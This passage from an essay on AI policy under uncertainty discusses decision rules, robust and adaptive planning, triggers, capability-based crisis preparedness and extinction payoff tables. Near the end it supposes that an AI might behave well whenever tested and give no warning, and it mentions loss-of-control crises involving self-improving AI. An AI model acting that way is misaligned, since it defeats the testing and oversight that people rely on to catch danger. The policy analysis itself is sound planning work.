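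This problem isn't limited to one rule. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such decision rules by the axioms they satisfy, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that some attractive axioms can't all be true of one rule. Suppose policy A scores 2 and 1 in two scenarios, and policy B scores 1 and 2. Without probabilities, the policies are equally good. If the second scenario is split into two copies, A scores 2, 1, 1 and B scores 1, 2, 2, and they should still be equal if splitting makes no difference. A third policy, C, scores 2, 2, 1. These are B's scores with the first and last swapped, so C equals B and must also equal A. But C should rank above A, because it scores higher in the middle scenario and the same in the other two.

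A planner who wants to ignore how scenarios are split therefore has to give up something else that seems reasonable. Minimax regret lets irrelevant options affect the choice, and it can fail to rank one policy above another even when the first is better in one scenario and no worse in any other. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule depends on how people divide up the possibilities.

### Policies that are good enough

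Many planners look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered, instead of the policy that some formula ranks best. Robert Lempert, who argued against assigning probabilities to climate scenarios, developed a method for this with colleagues at RAND. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the method with an early study of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The analysts simulated an economy, selected 1,611 plausible combinations of its uncertain values, and used them to look for policies with low regret across a wide range of futures. They also mapped the conditions under which each policy did better. Taxes and subsidies together could beat a tax alone if, for example, energy users had different preferences and could learn about new technologies by adopting them. Finally, the analysts searched for futures in which their recommended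 policy failed.

Such methods are good at finding a policy's weaknesses, but someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable. If the government in the example accepts a regret of up to 5, only hedging passes in all four scenarios. If it accepts at most 2, no policy passes in all four. Accelerating passes in three, more than any other policy, but it fails by an enormous margin in the fourth, which a count of passes doesn't show.

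Mogensen and Thorstad raise the further problem that to say a policy does well in "more" futures, an analyst has to measure how many futures there are, and that measure behaves like a probability distribution with equal weights. They find this objection hard to answer when planners count futures. They also note that there is little evidence of how well any decision method works over very long periods, because nobody has yet seen the results.

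### Plans that change with the evidence

A government may be able to revise its choice of policy over time. An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, which developments, or signposts, to watch for, and what to reconsider if they appear. A signpost linked to a specific decision is called a trigger.

Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach in their 2026 report for RAND. They call for contingency plans for cases that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and for explicit triggers for reassessment. Two of their examples are AI that can complete without help software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise scenarios in which advanced AI is still far away.

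According to the report, language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. The companies that make these models have a stake in AI policy, which is a reason to check the arguments carefully but not to reject them, since readers can inspect them like any others.

Sarma and colleagues separate policies worth having on any timeline from those worth having only on some. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and international forums would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety rules make sense only if transformative AI will arrive soon. Preparing too early also has drawbacks, including rules that favour large companies over new ones and research that nobody pursues. These drawbacks are easy to overlook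 because they are spread out and hard to measure.

They also match the timing of each response to its subject. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it, so security policy should respond to demonstrated capabilities. Support for research should continue throughout. Labour policy can wait for observed effects on jobs, but the government has to set up the systems for delivering unemployment support years in advance.

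Such delays limit how useful triggers can be. If the time horizon of the best public models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to 80 hours, or two working weeks, in under six months. If a government needs two years to respond, the horizon will grow about a hundredfold between the trigger and the response. To be ready for 80-hour tasks, the government would have needed a trigger set at less than one hour.

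Sarma and colleagues advise against having triggers automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. Their caution is reasonable, but a trigger that leads only to a meeting is easy to ignore. Some AI developers have gone further with "if-then commitments", which specify the safety measures a company will take if a model reaches a dangerous capability. But published thresholds differ between developers, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

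### Preparing capabilities for many crises

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) make that criticism of the thresholds in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which examines what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI crises. They cite the UK, where an influenza pandemic topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as they did with COVID-19.

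Instead of using one pair of axes for everything, the paper chooses three yes-or-no variables for each type of crisis.

| Type of crisis | Variables |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI improved itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Do they have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
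| Biological attack or accident | Does someone intend it? Do they have authority? Is access concentrated? |
| Cyber crisis | Does someone intend it? Is access concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Each type has eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, preferring the most severe when several fit. This approach makes good use of a few variables. Whether an AI has improved itself could transform a loss-of-control crisis, but it matters much less to a laboratory that has to trace a pathogen.

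The team then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and the harm it might do to others.

So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65, each at most twice, so the results are preliminary. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules, and if that holds up, governments could start on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed systems. Some loss-of-control scenarios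 needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with 11 of them might do little better than one with none.

Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario the same weight, and acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in their library therefore acts as a hidden weighting. A US federal list of emergency capabilities was skewed towards terrorism because 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios behind it concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues also don't specify when a government should start paying for each capability, so their list would have to be combined with triggers like those in the RAND report.

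### When one outcome is extinction

The hardest objection to all these methods is that there may be no robust policy. Hedging did well in the first example because it reduced the damage from a hostile AI from −20 to −5. A safety programme can't reduce the damage from extinction in this way, because it either prevents extinction or fails to. Suppose the scores are as follows.

| Policy | Lasting benefit | Hostile AI that safety work can stop | Hostile AI that only a halt can stop |
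|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Hedge | 800 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every policy has a maximum regret of 1,000. Minimax regret therefore selects halting if people consider extinction slightly worse than −1,000, and a different policy if they consider it slightly less bad. People disagree about the value of humanity's future by far more than that, so using minimax regret only replaces the dispute about policy with a dispute about values.

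Rough probabilities can help in choosing a policy. Hedging has the highest expected score if the stoppable hostile AI is more than a fifth as likely as the lasting benefit, and the unstoppable one is less than four-fifths as likely as the lasting benefit. Someone who gives the lasting benefit 60%, the stoppable hostile AI 30% and the unstoppable one 10% should hedge, and so should someone who gives them 50%, 15% and 35%.

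Halting may also sacrifice less than the table assumes. If a ten-year pause only delayed the benefits and reduced their value by a tenth, halting would score 900 in the first scenario. Its largest regret would fall to 100, and it would win easily. Unlike extinction, a pause can end, but some of its losses would be permanent, such as the deaths of people whom AI would have helped to cure.

The table also assumes that the government controls what happens. If it halts and a rival builds the hostile AI anyway, all three policies score −1,000 in both hostile scenarios. Every policy then has zero regret in those scenarios, because nothing the government does alone changes the outcome, and the rule recommends accelerating. If the government and its rival could agree to halt together, adding that option to the table would give the other three policies regret in the hostile scenarios again. Omitting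 a feasible treaty from the policies can therefore distort the choice as much as omitting the hostile AI from the scenarios.

Adaptive plans also need a warning that comes before the irreversible step. An AI that behaves well whenever people test it might give no warning. Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the capabilities needed only in the existential scenarios were all ways to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government would have to build these before any trigger occurred.

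A policy could also use triggers to permit actions instead of prohibiting them. Developers would need evidence of safety before taking an irreversible step, such as giving an AI control of weapons or letting it design its successor without supervision. If the AI was safe all along but nobody could prove it, people would lose a great deal because the step would never be allowed.
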